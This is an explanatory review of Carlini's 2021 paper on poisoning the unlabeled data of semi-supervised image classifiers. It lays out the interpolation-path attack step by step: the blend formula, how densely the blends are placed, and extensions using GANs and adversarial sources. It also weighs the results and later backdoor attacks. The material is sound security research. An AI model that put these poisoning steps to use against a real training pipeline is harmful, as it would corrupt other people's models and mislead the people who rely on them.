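# Carlini's "Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning" (USENIX Security 2021)

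## What is semi-supervised learning, and who can tamper with its unlabeled data?

*Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) is a computer security paper by Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google. Carlini showed that an attacker can often make a classifier give a chosen wrong answer for a chosen image by adding a few images to its unlabeled training data, sometimes as little as 0.1% of that data. He also found that the attack worked best against the most accurate training methods.

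Carlini, the sole author, posted the paper in May 2021 and published it that August at the USENIX Security Symposium, a leading academic conference on computer security. It won a Distinguished Paper Award and second place in the 2021 Internet Defense Prize. Carlini had helped develop MixMatch and FixMatch, two of the training methods he showed to be vulnerable.

### How a model labels its own data

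An image classifier learns to sort pictures into classes by training on examples. In supervised learning, a person labels every example, and the labels are often the expensive part. Carlini cites an estimate that ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs, cost several million dollars to collect. In medicine, one label can take a long analysis by several experts (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, *MixMatch*, 2019). Unlabeled pictures are cheaper because a program can download them from the web.

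Semi-supervised learning trains a model on a small set of labeled examples and a large set of unlabeled ones. Researchers usually test it on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as bird, horse and truck. They keep only 250 of the labels, or only 40. The model first learns from the labeled images. Then it guesses labels for the unlabeled ones and trains on these guesses, called pseudo-labels, as if a person had written them. If the guesses are mostly right, the model improves, and so do its next guesses.

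Sohn, Berthelot and colleagues (2020), in *FixMatch*, boiled this down to a short recipe. In their CIFAR-10 experiments each training step used 64 labeled images and 448 unlabeled ones. The labeled images went through ordinary supervised training. Each unlabeled image u went through the following steps:

1. The program makes a weakly augmented copy of u, flipping it at random and shifting it by up to 12.5%. The model computes a probability for every class.
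2. If the highest probability reaches the confidence threshold τ, set at 0.95, that class becomes the pseudo-label. If not, u has no effect in this step.
3. The program makes a strongly augmented copy, with heavy distortions and a blanked-out patch, and trains the model to give this copy the same pseudo-label.

The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is ℓₛ + λᵤℓᵤ. Here ℓₛ is the usual loss on the labeled images, λᵤ is a fixed weight (1 in these experiments), and the unlabeled part is

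ℓᵤ = (1/n) Σ 1[max q(u) ≥ τ] · H(ŷ(u), p(A(u)))

The sum runs over the n unlabeled images in the step. For each image u, q(u) is the class probabilities on the weakly augmented copy, ŷ(u) is the most probable class, and p(A(u)) is the class probabilities on the strongly augmented copy. The bracket equals 1 when the probability of ŷ(u) meets the threshold and 0 otherwise. H is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the pseudo-label ŷ(u) on the strongly augmented copy.

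Suppose the model gives the weak copy of a picture a 0.97 probability of being a truck, and the strong copy only 0.60. The picture then adds −ln 0.60, or about 0.51, to the sum, and training raises the 0.60. If the first probability were 0.80, the picture would add nothing because 0.80 is below the threshold. Few guesses reach the threshold early in training, so the unlabeled images have little influence at first and gain more as the model's confidence rises.

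The threshold tests only the model's confidence, so a wrong guess passes if the model is confident enough in it. Carlini's attack exploits this with a series of images that blend one picture into another, which leads the model to give the second picture the first one's label.

MixMatch, the older of the two methods, uses sharpening instead of a threshold. The model makes predictions for two weakly augmented copies of each unlabeled image, averages them, and sharpens the average. Sharpening raises each probability to the power 1/T, with T below 1, then divides by the total so the results add up to 1. Berthelot and colleagues set T to 0.5, which squares each probability. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.36 and 0.16, and dividing by 0.52 gives about 0.69 and 0.31. The model then trains toward a more confident prediction than the one it made. MixMatch also blends pairs of training images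 and their labels, a technique called MixUp. On CIFAR-10 with 250 labels, removing sharpening raised the error rate from 11.8% to 27.8%, and removing MixUp instead raised it to 39.1%.

Carlini's third main target was UDA (Unsupervised Data Augmentation), which sharpens the model's predictions, discards the unconfident ones, and trains on strongly augmented copies of the images, an idea later used in FixMatch. He also tried four older methods. Pseudo-Labels, the basic version, trains the model on labels it predicts itself. Mean Teacher takes its predictions from a running average of the model's past weights, which is steadier than the current model. The Pi Model trains the network to give the same output on two randomly varied passes over one image. Virtual Adversarial Training (VAT) searches for the small change to an image that would most alter the model's output, then trains the model to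 give the same output despite that change.

Carlini writes that FixMatch reaches about 5% error on CIFAR-10 and that none of the four older methods does better than 45%. The two papers he had co-written give a less lopsided picture. These are their error rates with 250 labels:

| Method | Berthelot and colleagues, 2019 | Sohn and colleagues, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pi Model | 53.0% | 54.3% |
| Pseudo-Labels | 50.0% | 49.8% |
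| Mean Teacher | 47.3% | 32.3% |
| VAT | 36.0% | not tested |
| MixMatch | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| UDA | not tested | 8.8% |
| FixMatch | not tested | 5.1% |

So VAT had an error below 45% in one paper, and Mean Teacher did in the other. The best older result is still about six times FixMatch's error, but the gap is partly due to having so few labels. With 4,000 labels, Sohn and colleagues measured errors of 9.2% for Mean Teacher and 4.3% for FixMatch.

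Those scores date from 2019 and 2020. Semi-supervised learning is still in use, though much of the work now starts from foundation models, large networks that have already learned from millions of images. *Revisiting semi-supervised learning in the era of foundation models* (2025) reports that such networks can still gain from unlabeled data but need a training method made for them, in which several networks combine their pseudo-labels. In *Enhancing Semi-supervised Learning with Zero-shot Pseudolabels* (2025), a foundation model guesses the labels for another model. FixMatch is still used too. The experiments in *Label-Efficient Dataset Pruning via Semi-Supervised Pseudo-Labeling* (2026) use it to label a pool of images before choosing which ones to keep. Papers on semi-supervised learning were still appearing in the autumn of 2026, including *HDVS* (2026), on classifying images pixel by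 pixel, and *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026). Guesses still take the place of human labels, and the change is mainly in which model makes them.

### What the attacker can do

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In Carlini's threat model, the victim has a few labeled examples and scrapes the public internet for similar, unlabeled images. He cites a classifier whose makers collected a billion images from Instagram. When data is collected this way, anyone who can upload a picture can place it in the training data.

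The attacker picks a target image, x*, and an incorrect label, y*, and succeeds if the trained model gives x* the label y*. The attacker may add examples to the unlabeled set, but they must total less than 1% of its size. Carlini took this limit from a decade of earlier work on poisoning. The attacker cannot add or change labels or modify the training program, and does not alter the target image when the trained model classifies it.

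Carlini assumes the attacker knows the type of network, the training method, and at least part of the labeled set. He suggests that the labeled examples might leak through a security breach or attacks that extract training data from a model. Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr (2022), in *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data*, think an attacker with access to the labeled set has little practical relevance, because that set is small and its owners inspect it well. Their own attacker knows the classes and the training method but has none of the victim's data. Carlini also built a version of his attack that needs no labeled examples, but it requires more poisoned data and succeeds less often.

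Poisoning a given percentage of a dataset is harder when the dataset is larger. For CIFAR-10, 0.1% is 50 images, which would take an attacker an afternoon at most, but for a billion Instagram images it is a million uploads. Carlini's largest dataset held about 600,000 images, so we can't tell from his percentages how many images an attacker would need at web scale.

People could inspect the unlabeled images before training, but Carlini argues that this "eliminates the value of collecting unlabeled data", because a victim able to review every image could have labeled them all and used supervised learning. This is convincing when checking an image takes about as much work as labeling it. Checking is often easier, as Carlini concedes later in the paper. It may take a doctor to find signs of disease in a medical scan, but anybody can throw out a picture that isn't a medical scan. It is also easier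 to confirm that a photograph shows a dog than to name the breed.

His argument therefore rules out full expert review but not a quick glance at each image. However, a glance would catch only images that look wrong, and a person who spent one second on each of a billion images would need almost 32 years without sleep. Carlini proposes having software pick out a small number of suspicious images for people to check.

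### Earlier attacks, and the claim to be first

Poisoning was an established subject by 2021. Some attackers want only to make a model worse in general. Carlini recounts an early case in which researchers tampered with 1% of a spam filter's training data and brought its accuracy down to chance. In targeted poisoning, which Carlini studied, the attacker wants one wrong answer and leaves the rest of the model's behavior alone, so the victim sees nothing odd in the overall accuracy. In a backdoor attack, the attacker teaches the model to give a chosen label to any image that contains a trigger, such as a small patch of pixels. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) point out in *Witches' Brew* that a backdoor works on images the attacker has not seen in advance, but the attacker has to alter those images as well as the training data.

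The crudest targeted poisoning attack on labeled data inserts the target image under the wrong label, which a person checking the labels would spot. Clean-label attacks avoid this by using only correctly labeled images. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, for example, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) slightly altered pictures of hooks so that their features inside a neural network surrounded those of a chosen picture of a fish. A person would still label the altered pictures as hooks, but a model that learns to classify them all as hooks will tend to classify the fish as a hook too. The attack succeeded more than half the time with 1% of the training set poisoned.

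Carlini compares this 1% of labeled data with his own 0.1% of unlabeled data to show how exposed unlabeled data is, but the comparison overstates the difference. In September 2020, Geiping and colleagues had already made a clean-label attack work on ImageNet by altering 0.1% of the training images, changing no pixel value by more than 8 steps. The two attacks differ more in effort than in the share of data they poison. Geiping and colleagues had to optimize their poison against a trained model so that each training step on it would push the victim's model toward the wrong answer. Carlini's basic attack needs no such optimization, and because nobody labels the data, the attacker can put the target image itself in the training set.

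The closest precedent for Carlini's method is in clustering, where an algorithm groups data without any labels. In *Is Data Clustering in Adversarial Settings Secure?*, Biggio, Pillai and colleagues (2013) studied attacks that place "bridge" points between two groups so that the algorithm merges them, an idea they credit to Dutrisac and Skillicorn. They tested single-linkage clustering, which measures the distance between two groups by their two closest members, so a single point in the gap can be enough to join the groups even if their centers are far apart. In *Poisoning Behavioral Malware Clustering* (2014), Biggio and other colleagues used bridges to attack software that sorts malicious programs into families. They wanted to disrupt the whole grouping, whereas Carlini adapted the bridge to change the label of one chosen image.

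Carlini lists "the first semi-supervised poisoning attack" among his contributions. Taken literally, this is wrong, because he cites an earlier one. *A Unified Framework for Data Poisoning Attack to Graph-based Semi-supervised Learning* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on methods that spread labels along links between similar examples. On a task with two classes of handwritten digits and 50 labels among 50,000 images, flipping two of the labels reduced the model to random guessing. *Influence-Driven Data Poisoning in Graph-Based Semi-Supervised Classifiers* (December 2020) describes another attack that uses wrong labels.

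Elsewhere in the paper, Carlini makes the narrower claim that he is the first to study the poisoning of *unlabeled* data in semi-supervised learning. But *DeHiB*, by Yan, Li and colleagues (2021), had already described planting a backdoor through unlabeled images. They published it at the AAAI conference of 2–9 February 2021 (AAAI, 2023), about three months before Carlini posted his paper. His reference list does not include it.

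DeHiB came earlier, but it did not hold up well in later tests. The attacker first trains a model on the victim's labeled data and uses it to compute small changes that make a model classify images as the desired class. The attacker then adds the trigger and hopes that the victim's model will assign the desired pseudo-label. Shejwalkar and colleagues retested the attack on CIFAR-10 against five semi-supervised methods, with 0.2% of the training data poisoned. It succeeded between 11% and 36% of the time when the attacker had the victim's labeled data, and about 1% of the time otherwise. They explain that strong augmentation removes the small changes, so the images never receive the pseudo-label that the attacker needs. Carlini therefore seems to have been first only in targeted poisoning, as his is the earliest of these attacks to use unlabeled data alone to change a model's prediction for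 a single, unaltered image.

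## How do unlabeled images make the model mislabel a chosen picture?

Carlini calls his attack Interpolation Consistency Poisoning. Interpolation means blending one picture into another, and consistency is the rule in semi-supervised training that the model should give the same answer for slightly different versions of an image. The attacker uses this rule to move a label, in small steps, from a picture it fits to one where it is wrong.

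### Building the path

Suppose the attacker wants the model to classify a particular photograph of a truck as a bird. The truck photograph is the target image x\*, and "bird" is the desired label y\*. The attacker takes these steps:

1. Pick a source image x′, which is a picture of a bird from the victim's labeled data.
2. Blend it pixel by pixel into the truck, using x = (1 − α)x′ + αx\*. Setting α to 0 gives the bird, and setting it to 1 gives the truck.
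3. Make a series of these blends, with α running from 0 to 1 and both ends included.
4. Put them all, without labels, where the victim will collect them.

If a pixel has a brightness of 200 in the bird picture and 40 in the truck picture, on a scale from 0 to 255, then at α = 0.25 its brightness in the blend is 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 40 = 160. The whole image looks mostly like the bird, with a faint truck over it.

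The attacker only adds these unlabeled images, and the bird in the victim's labeled set keeps its correct label. The attacker adds the truck photograph unchanged, as the last image on the path.

### Why the label travels

Adding the truck alone would not work, because the model learns from its labeled examples what trucks look like. It predicts "truck" for the new picture and trains on that correct label. Carlini illustrates this with a diagram of two classes of points separated by a boundary. A single new point near the boundary gets the label of the side it is on, and the boundary hardly moves. When he adds a path of points instead, the boundary bends to enclose the whole path, including the end in the other class's region.

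Early in training, the model learns the labeled images, including the bird x′. The next image on the path is almost identical to x′, so the model gives it almost the same output. Carlini offers two reasons. One is that neural networks have a low average Lipschitz constant, meaning that a small change to the input usually makes only a small change to the output. Adversarial examples, in which someone has searched for a tiny change that flips the answer, are exceptions, but a plain blend is unlikely to produce one. The other reason is that augmentation has already trained the model on slightly altered copies of x′.

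Once the model is confident enough that the second image is a bird, it trains on that label. This raises its confidence that the third image is a bird above the threshold, so it trains on that label too, and so on along the path. Each label is reasonable given the one before it. By the end, the model has trained itself to label the truck a bird through the same process it uses to learn from unpoisoned data.

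Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, proved that this process gives accurate models under two main conditions. First, any small group of images in a class has a larger neighborhood within that class. Second, images from different classes are rarely neighbors. Under these conditions, correctly labeled neighbors outweigh the model's wrong guesses and correct them. Carlini deliberately breaks the second condition by supplying a chain of neighbors that leads from birds to trucks.

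The theorem and the attack are compatible because the theorem concerns accuracy over the data as a whole and tolerates a few neighbors from different classes, while the attacker needs only one wrong answer. Wei and colleagues also point out that the images in a real training set all lie far apart. That probably helps the attacker, since the truck's closest neighbors in the training data will then be the blends rather than other trucks.

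Carlini tested his explanation by recording the model's predictions after every epoch, or round of training, in one FixMatch run on CIFAR-10. If he was right, the model's confidence in the desired label should rise for every image in the path, and the images should take on that label in order, starting from the source. At first the model gave each image a 10% probability of having the desired label, the chance rate for ten classes. After about ten epochs it classified the source correctly. It then began assigning the desired label to the blend at α = 0.25 and to later images in the path, and its prediction for the target began to change to that label around epoch 80. By the end of training, the model gave every image in the path the desired label.

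This is only one run, but the blends nearer the source changed first. There would be no reason for that order if the model had mislabeled the target by accident.

The first few steps may need little help from self-training. Connor and Emanuele (2022), in *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning*, trained an ordinary supervised classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested it on blended images that also contained a backdoor trigger. It mostly gave the blends the class of the first picture when α was small, but did so less and less often as α grew. A semi-supervised model has to learn to give that class to the blends with larger α by training on its own guesses.

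Carlini sees a more general problem behind the attack. In supervised learning, developers specify the right answers but not how the model should reach them, and models sometimes learn unintended shortcuts. With unlabeled data, developers don't fully specify the right answers either, so a model can classify this one truck as a bird and still match every label they supplied.

### Where to put the blends

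An attacker who can add only a few images must choose where on the path to place them. Carlini describes the placement with a density function ρ(α), which is high where the blends should be close together. He fixes the two ends and draws the other values of α at random, in proportion to ρ. His standard choice is ρ(α) = 1.5 − α.

Take the 50 images that make up 0.1% of CIFAR-10. The area under 1.5 − α between 0 and 1 is exactly 1, so the expected share of images between the source and a point a is

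1.5a − a²/2

For a = 0.25 the expression gives 0.344, so about 17 of the 50 images fall in the first quarter of the path. About 8 fall in the last quarter, and the median is at (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.38. The blends are three times as dense at the source as at the target, so for the pixel that goes from 200 to 40, a typical step changes the brightness by about 2 near the bird and about 6 near the truck.

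Carlini tested eleven densities on FixMatch with 40 labeled images, making eight attempts with each density at each poisoning rate. The table shows seven of the densities. Its image counts are averages calculated from the formulas for 50 images, and fixing the two ends changes each count by at most one.

| Density | First quarter | Middle half | Last quarter | Success at 0.1% | At 0.2% | At 0.5% |
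|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 − α | 17 | 25 | 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| (1 − α)² + 0.5 | 19 | 23 | 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 1 − α | 22 | 25 | 3 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| 1 (uniform) | 12.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| α | 3 | 25 | 22 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| α⁴ + (1 − α)⁴ | 19 | 12 | 19 | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| (1 − α)² | 29 | 20 | 1 | 0 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

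The label stops spreading from the source image toward the target where the blended images are too far apart. When the density of blends followed (1 − α)², the label spread to about α = 0.9, just short of the target, because there were too few blends near that end. When the density followed α, which puts more blends near the target, the label usually stopped near the source. Whenever it spread past α = 0.25, it reached the target, because the blends only get denser from there.

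Eight attempts are enough to show that (1 − α)² is a bad choice at 0.1%, but not that 1.5 − α is the best one. If 1.5 − α and the uniform density worked equally well, a gap as wide as 7 successes against 4 would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. The density (1 − α)² + 0.5 places the images almost exactly as 1.5 − α does, yet it succeeded five times instead of seven, which suggests that differences of this size are mostly noise. Placement also matters much less when the attacker can add more images. At 0.5%, seven of the eleven densities succeeded every time, and the other four succeeded at least six times out of eight.

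### Attackers who know less, or more

The basic attack requires an image from the victim's labeled set. Carlini first tried to remove this requirement by using a source image from outside that set and changing nothing else. In every trial, the model gave both ends of the path the same label, but it was rarely the one he wanted. Most often it was a third class, which in the example would be neither bird nor truck. By chance, the model had labeled some blend in the middle as, say, a frog with enough confidence to pass the threshold, and that label had spread in both directions. The first label to pass the threshold spreads along the path, so the attack uses a labeled source to ensure that this is the label the attacker chose.

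To make up for the missing label, Carlini picked additional images and connected each to the source with its own path. This made the model more likely to label the source correctly before it settled on a wrong label. Across three training methods and two datasets, the attack then succeeded in 17 of 48 attempts at a poisoning rate of 0.5%, and in 24 of 48 at 1%. On CIFAR-10, 1% is 500 images, which is ten times as many as in the basic attack and the most his threat model allows.

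Even when the attack failed to produce the label the attacker chose, the model always gave the target a wrong label. That may be enough for an attacker who only wants to get a picture past a filter.

Shejwalkar and colleagues later developed a backdoor attack that needs less poison and no access to the victim's data. The attacker overlays a faint, repeating grid on ordinary pictures of the desired class. The model labels these pictures correctly and gradually learns to associate the grid with the class. At a poisoning rate of 0.2%, more than 80% of test images carrying the grid got the desired label in most of the combinations of method and dataset they tried. The attack works only on images that carry the grid, whereas Carlini's also works on a picture that someone else controls.

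Carlini's second extension deals with the odd look of the blends, which could give them away at a glance. He made the intermediate images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into a realistic picture. Moving gradually from one vector to another changes the content of the picture. A face might turn from left to right, for example, where a pixel blend would show two faded faces on top of each other. The attacker finds vectors z′ and z\* that roughly reproduce the source and target, and then generates

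xᵢ = G((1 − αᵢ)z′ + αᵢz\*)

A generated version rarely matches the real picture exactly, so the attacker adds a short pixel blend at each end to connect the two.

This version succeeded in 9 of 10 trials on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 1%. Carlini attributes the slightly lower success rate to a less direct path between the two images, though one failure in ten trials may be chance. He does not report testing whether people found the generated images less suspicious. The attacker now needs a generator that can produce this kind of picture. In university class notes on the paper (*CY 7790, Lecture 10*), Abascal and Chaudhari (2021) consider having to train one the main drawback. Carlini avoided this by using a network already trained on CIFAR-10.

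Developers often fine-tune an existing model, meaning that they continue its training on new data. The third extension assumes that the attacker has the existing model's weights and so doesn't need to start from a real bird. The attacker can search for the smallest change δ that makes that model label x\* + δ as a bird, and use the result as the source. This source is an adversarial example, which should still look like the truck to a person. The bird label then has to spread only along a very short path from the source to the real truck.

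To test this, Carlini trained a model on half of the unlabeled data and gave its weights to the attacker. He then added the poisoned images to the other half and resumed training. With 0.1% of the unlabeled data poisoned, the attack succeeded in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 7 of 8 for the basic attack at the same poisoning rate. Carlini describes it as even more effective than the basic attack, but its success rate was no higher in these trials. Its clearer advantage is speed, as he found that the model began mislabeling the target very quickly.

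It is a little surprising that this works, because augmentation made the small adversarial changes in *DeHiB* ineffective when Shejwalkar and colleagues retested it. One likely reason for the difference is that Carlini's attacker computes the change on the victim's own starting weights, while the *DeHiB* attacker has to use a substitute model.

### What did not help

Carlini also reports several ideas that failed, including building paths from several source images to the same target, so that if the label stopped spreading along one path it might still reach the target along another. For the same number of images, a single path always did better, probably because its images are closer together. Spreading 50 images evenly along one path puts them about 0.02 apart in α, while splitting them into five paths of ten leaves gaps of about 0.1.

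Carlini could not derive the best density either, despite trying three approaches. In the first, he trained classifiers repeatedly, using binary search to decide where the next image should go. In the second, he started with 500 images and removed them for as long as the attack kept working. In the third, he calculated how far from a training image the model's confidence would still rise. All three failed because the value of any one image depends on which others are present. The step-by-step searches tended to produce paths that needed more images than even spacing did, so he chose 1.5 − α by trial and error.

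Adding a little random noise to the blends made no difference, and adding more made the attack less effective. The noise was meant to prevent duplicates, which can occur because pixels take only whole-number values, so two blends with nearly equal α can come out as the same picture. But duplicates are useful, because the model trains on a repeated image twice as often.

In some runs the label reached α = 0.9 and went no further, because the model's guesses stopped changing after a certain point in training. Carlini did not find out why. He also let the attacker add one correctly labeled image and tried several ways of designing it, but none worked better than choosing a good source image.

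Carlini could not predict which source images would work well. He paired 40 sources with 40 targets and trained a model on each of the 1,600 combinations. Some sources worked against almost any target and others against very few. In a discussion, the class that Abascal and Chaudhari took notes for guessed that the less effective sources might lie unusually far from the rest of the data.

Later work has made some progress on predicting which *targets* are vulnerable, at least in supervised learning. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, trained 100 models on clean CIFAR-10 data and recorded how consistently they classified each test image correctly during training. They then ran the clean-label attack from *Witches' Brew* against images at both extremes. For airplanes, the attack succeeded 47% of the time against the images most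 consistently classified correctly and 94% of the time against the least.

The measure is much less useful for ordinary images. In a random sample of 200 airplane pictures, its correlation with the success of the same attack was only −0.14. It also did not reliably predict success on a harder dataset with 200 classes, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the models having too few examples of each class to learn well.

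Carlini's attacker has usually already settled on a target and can choose only the source. The only method Carlini could offer for choosing it was to train a model with each candidate and check the result. A single FixMatch run on CIFAR-10 took him 20 hours on a GPU, so testing 40 candidates on one GPU would take more than a month.

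## How often did the attack succeed, and why were more accurate methods easier to poison?

Carlini first tried the attack on FixMatch, using CIFAR-10 with 40 labels and 50 poisoned images, or 0.1% of the unlabeled data. He made eight attempts, each with a new random pair of source and target images, and seven succeeded. He then varied the training method, the dataset and the poisoning rate, again with eight attempts per combination. The added datasets were SVHN, which has about 600,000 photographs of house numbers, and STL-10, which he considered the most realistic because its 100,000 unlabeled images resemble the 1,000 labeled ones but come from a slightly different source.

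The table gives the number of successes out of eight at poisoning rates of 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.5%, in that order.

| Dataset | Labels | MixMatch | UDA | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 5, 6, 8 | 5, 7, 8 | 7, 8, 8 |
| SVHN | 40 | 4, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 6 | 7, 7, 8 |
| STL-10 | 1,000 | 4, 6, 7 | not tested | 6, 8, 8 |

Overall, the attack succeeded 67% of the time when 0.1% of the unlabeled data was poisoned and 91% of the time when 0.5% was. The poisoned models were as accurate on ordinary test images as unpoisoned ones.

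Eight attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate. With 7 successes out of 8, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to nearly 100%, and with 4 out of 8 it runs from 16% to 84%. Carlini says he would have preferred more attempts, but a single FixMatch run on STL-10 took over five days. The results are noisy enough that the attack on MixMatch, using SVHN with 40 labels and 0.1% poisoning, has 4 successes in one table and 6 in another. Pooling the attempts at 0.1% poisoning gives a more reliable estimate. With 43 successes in 64 attempts, the interval is roughly 55% to 77%, or somewhat wider because Carlini reused the same image pairs across methods.

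His largest experiment tested FixMatch on the grid of 1,600 pairs of source and target images. To save time, he removed half of the unlabeled images and trained for a quarter of the usual epochs, and the success rate dropped to 51%. He attributes the drop to the reduced training. But he also kept the poisoning rate at 0.1% of the smaller dataset, which left 25 images for each path instead of 50, so wider gaps between the blends may be partly responsible.

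In the grid, success depended on the target image as well as the source. Some targets almost never received the desired label, while others received it with nearly any source. The attack succeeded 85% of the time when the desired label was "bird" or "cat", but only 25% of the time when it was "horse". The target's true class made little difference. Each desired label had only four source images, though, and sources varied so much that the low rate for "horse" may just reflect four poor source images.

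### The link with accuracy

Carlini then compared all seven training methods on CIFAR-10 with 250 labels and a poisoning rate of 0.2%, training ten models for each. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch. The four older methods reached only about 60% accuracy at best, and the attack rarely worked on them and never on Mean Teacher. Lower accuracy should make accidental success more likely, because a model that misclassifies 40% of images will give the target the desired label by chance about once in 20 attempts, if its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes.

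The older methods might have resisted the attack for some reason unrelated to accuracy. Carlini saw no way to make them more accurate, so he tested this by making the three strong methods less accurate. He trained them for fewer steps with a slightly smaller network, so that they reached only 70–80% accuracy. The attack then succeeded less often on them, and across all the methods its success rose with accuracy.

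Carlini hypothesizes that more accurate methods are easier to poison because they extract more "meaning" from the unlabeled data. With 40 labels and 50,000 images, each label has to spread to 1,250 images on average, and a method can reach 95% accuracy only if it spreads labels very effectively. The attack relies on the same ability, so a method that learns little from unlabeled images will also learn little from the poisoned ones.

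If this is right, more accurate models should be easier to poison only when their accuracy comes from the unlabeled data. Accuracy gained from extra labels should not make the attack easier, and might make it harder. Carlini tested this at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The table shows how many attacks out of eight succeeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10: 40 labels | 250 | 4,000 | SVHN: 40 labels | 250 | 4,000 |
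|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| UDA | 5 | 5 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| FixMatch | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

More labels, which leave a model less to guess, seem to have protected MixMatch and UDA on CIFAR-10, but they did nothing for FixMatch and little on SVHN. Even MixMatch's drop from 5 successes to 1 could be chance, since a gap that large would occur about one time in eight if labels had no effect. Carlini concludes that more accurate methods tend to be easier to poison, but that a more accurate model isn't necessarily easier to poison.

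Carlini also cites SVHN as evidence that more accurate methods are easier to poison, with 20 successes in 24 attempts for FixMatch and 15 in 24 for MixMatch. Those totals come from this test of label counts, but he gives them while discussing the test of poisoning rates, where the totals were 22 and 14. The mistake doesn't weaken his argument, because the gap between the two methods is wider with the correct totals.

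### Other explanations

The main weakness of the experiment is that shorter training could reduce the attack's success by itself. The false label takes time to spread along the path of poisoned images, and in the one run that Carlini recorded in detail, it began to reach the target only around epoch 80. If training stops early, the label may not reach the target, however well the method uses unlabeled data. The grid results also suggest this, because every run used FixMatch and success still fell when he shortened training and used fewer poisoned images. The weakened models therefore show that something about full training helps the attacker, but not that it is accuracy.

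A better test, which Carlini does not report trying, might have been to raise an older method's accuracy by giving it more labels. Sohn and colleagues had measured an error of 9.2% for Mean Teacher with 4,000 labels. If the attack still failed against a Mean Teacher model that accurate, the way the method learns would matter more than its accuracy.

Another possible explanation is that Carlini unintentionally designed the attack to suit the newer methods, since he did most of his experiments on them. He raises this himself but thinks it unlikely because the attack is so simple. His answer seems fair for the gap between the new and old methods, which is too large for minor tuning to explain, but less convincing for the differences among the three newer methods. He chose the spacing of the blends by testing it on FixMatch, which probably made the attack fit that method best. Across CIFAR-10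 and SVHN in the first table, the attack succeeded 45 times out of 48 against FixMatch, 36 against UDA and 33 against MixMatch. The methods rank in the same order by accuracy, but one would also expect these results if he had fitted the attack to FixMatch.

FixMatch also differs from UDA and MixMatch in using all-or-nothing pseudo-labels, while their sharpened probabilities keep some uncertainty. All-or-nothing labels might help false labels spread, regardless of the method's accuracy. That can't be the full explanation, because the old Pseudo-Labels method also uses them and the attack rarely worked on it.

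### Later attacks on semi-supervised learning

Backdoor experiments by Shejwalkar and colleagues (ICCV 2023) provide a partial check. They covered five methods, including two that Carlini had not tested: ReMixMatch, a successor to MixMatch with stronger augmentation, and FlexMatch, a version of FixMatch that adjusts the confidence threshold for each class. The table gives the unpoisoned model's accuracy, followed by the backdoor's success rate, both in percent. The poisoning rate was 0.2%, except for UDA on CIFAR-10, where it was 0.1%.

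| Method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 92.2, 96.8 | 94.4, 83.7 | 86.7, 86.2 |
| ReMixMatch | 91.3, 84.3 | 87.6, 51.1 | 91.7, 82.2 |
| UDA | 89.5, 81.5 | 95.0, 95.5 | 88.1, 57.1 |
| FixMatch | 91.1, 88.1 | 94.5, 97.1 | 92.1, 92.4 |
| FlexMatch | 94.3, 87.9 | 85.4, 50.1 | 88.1, 49.8 |

At first sight, the link between a method's accuracy and how easy it was to poison seems inconsistent. On SVHN, the two least accurate methods were by far the hardest to attack, but on STL-10 the least accurate method, MixMatch, was the second easiest. On CIFAR-10, only two methods were harder to attack than FlexMatch, the most accurate one.

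However, the methods were not tested under the same conditions. Shejwalkar and colleagues gave MixMatch 4,000 labels on CIFAR-10 and the other methods 100, and they used a stronger trigger against MixMatch and ReMixMatch than against the rest. UDA, FixMatch and FlexMatch can be compared more fairly because they had the same number of labels and the same trigger strength within each dataset. Among these three, the attack was much more successful against the more accurate methods on SVHN and STL-10. On CIFAR-10, FlexMatch was three points more accurate than FixMatch but equally vulnerable. I think this is weak support for Carlini, and it comes from methods that were all fairly accurate, none as poor as the older ones in his comparison.

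Shejwalkar and colleagues also varied the backdoor's target class. With a few exceptions, the attack did worse for classes that the model recognized poorly. On CIFAR-10, FixMatch correctly classified only 72% of the test images of birds and 65% of those of cats, and the backdoor was less successful for both. They explain that fewer of the poisoned images then receive the right pseudo-label. Accuracy was high for frogs and ships, but the attack succeeded only about 65% of the time, perhaps because these classes are so easy that the model can learn them without relying on the trigger.

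Oddly, birds and cats were the best desired labels in Carlini's grid. This may be because his attack starts from one picture that already has its label, while the backdoor needs the model to recognize many unlabeled pictures of the class. High accuracy on the attacked class may therefore help a backdoor without helping his attack.

Shejwalkar and colleagues had little success when they adapted the path to backdoors. They tried ten paths of ten images, each leading from an ordinary picture to a copy of it with a trigger added. They suspect that the model learned almost nothing about the trigger from blends in which it was faint.

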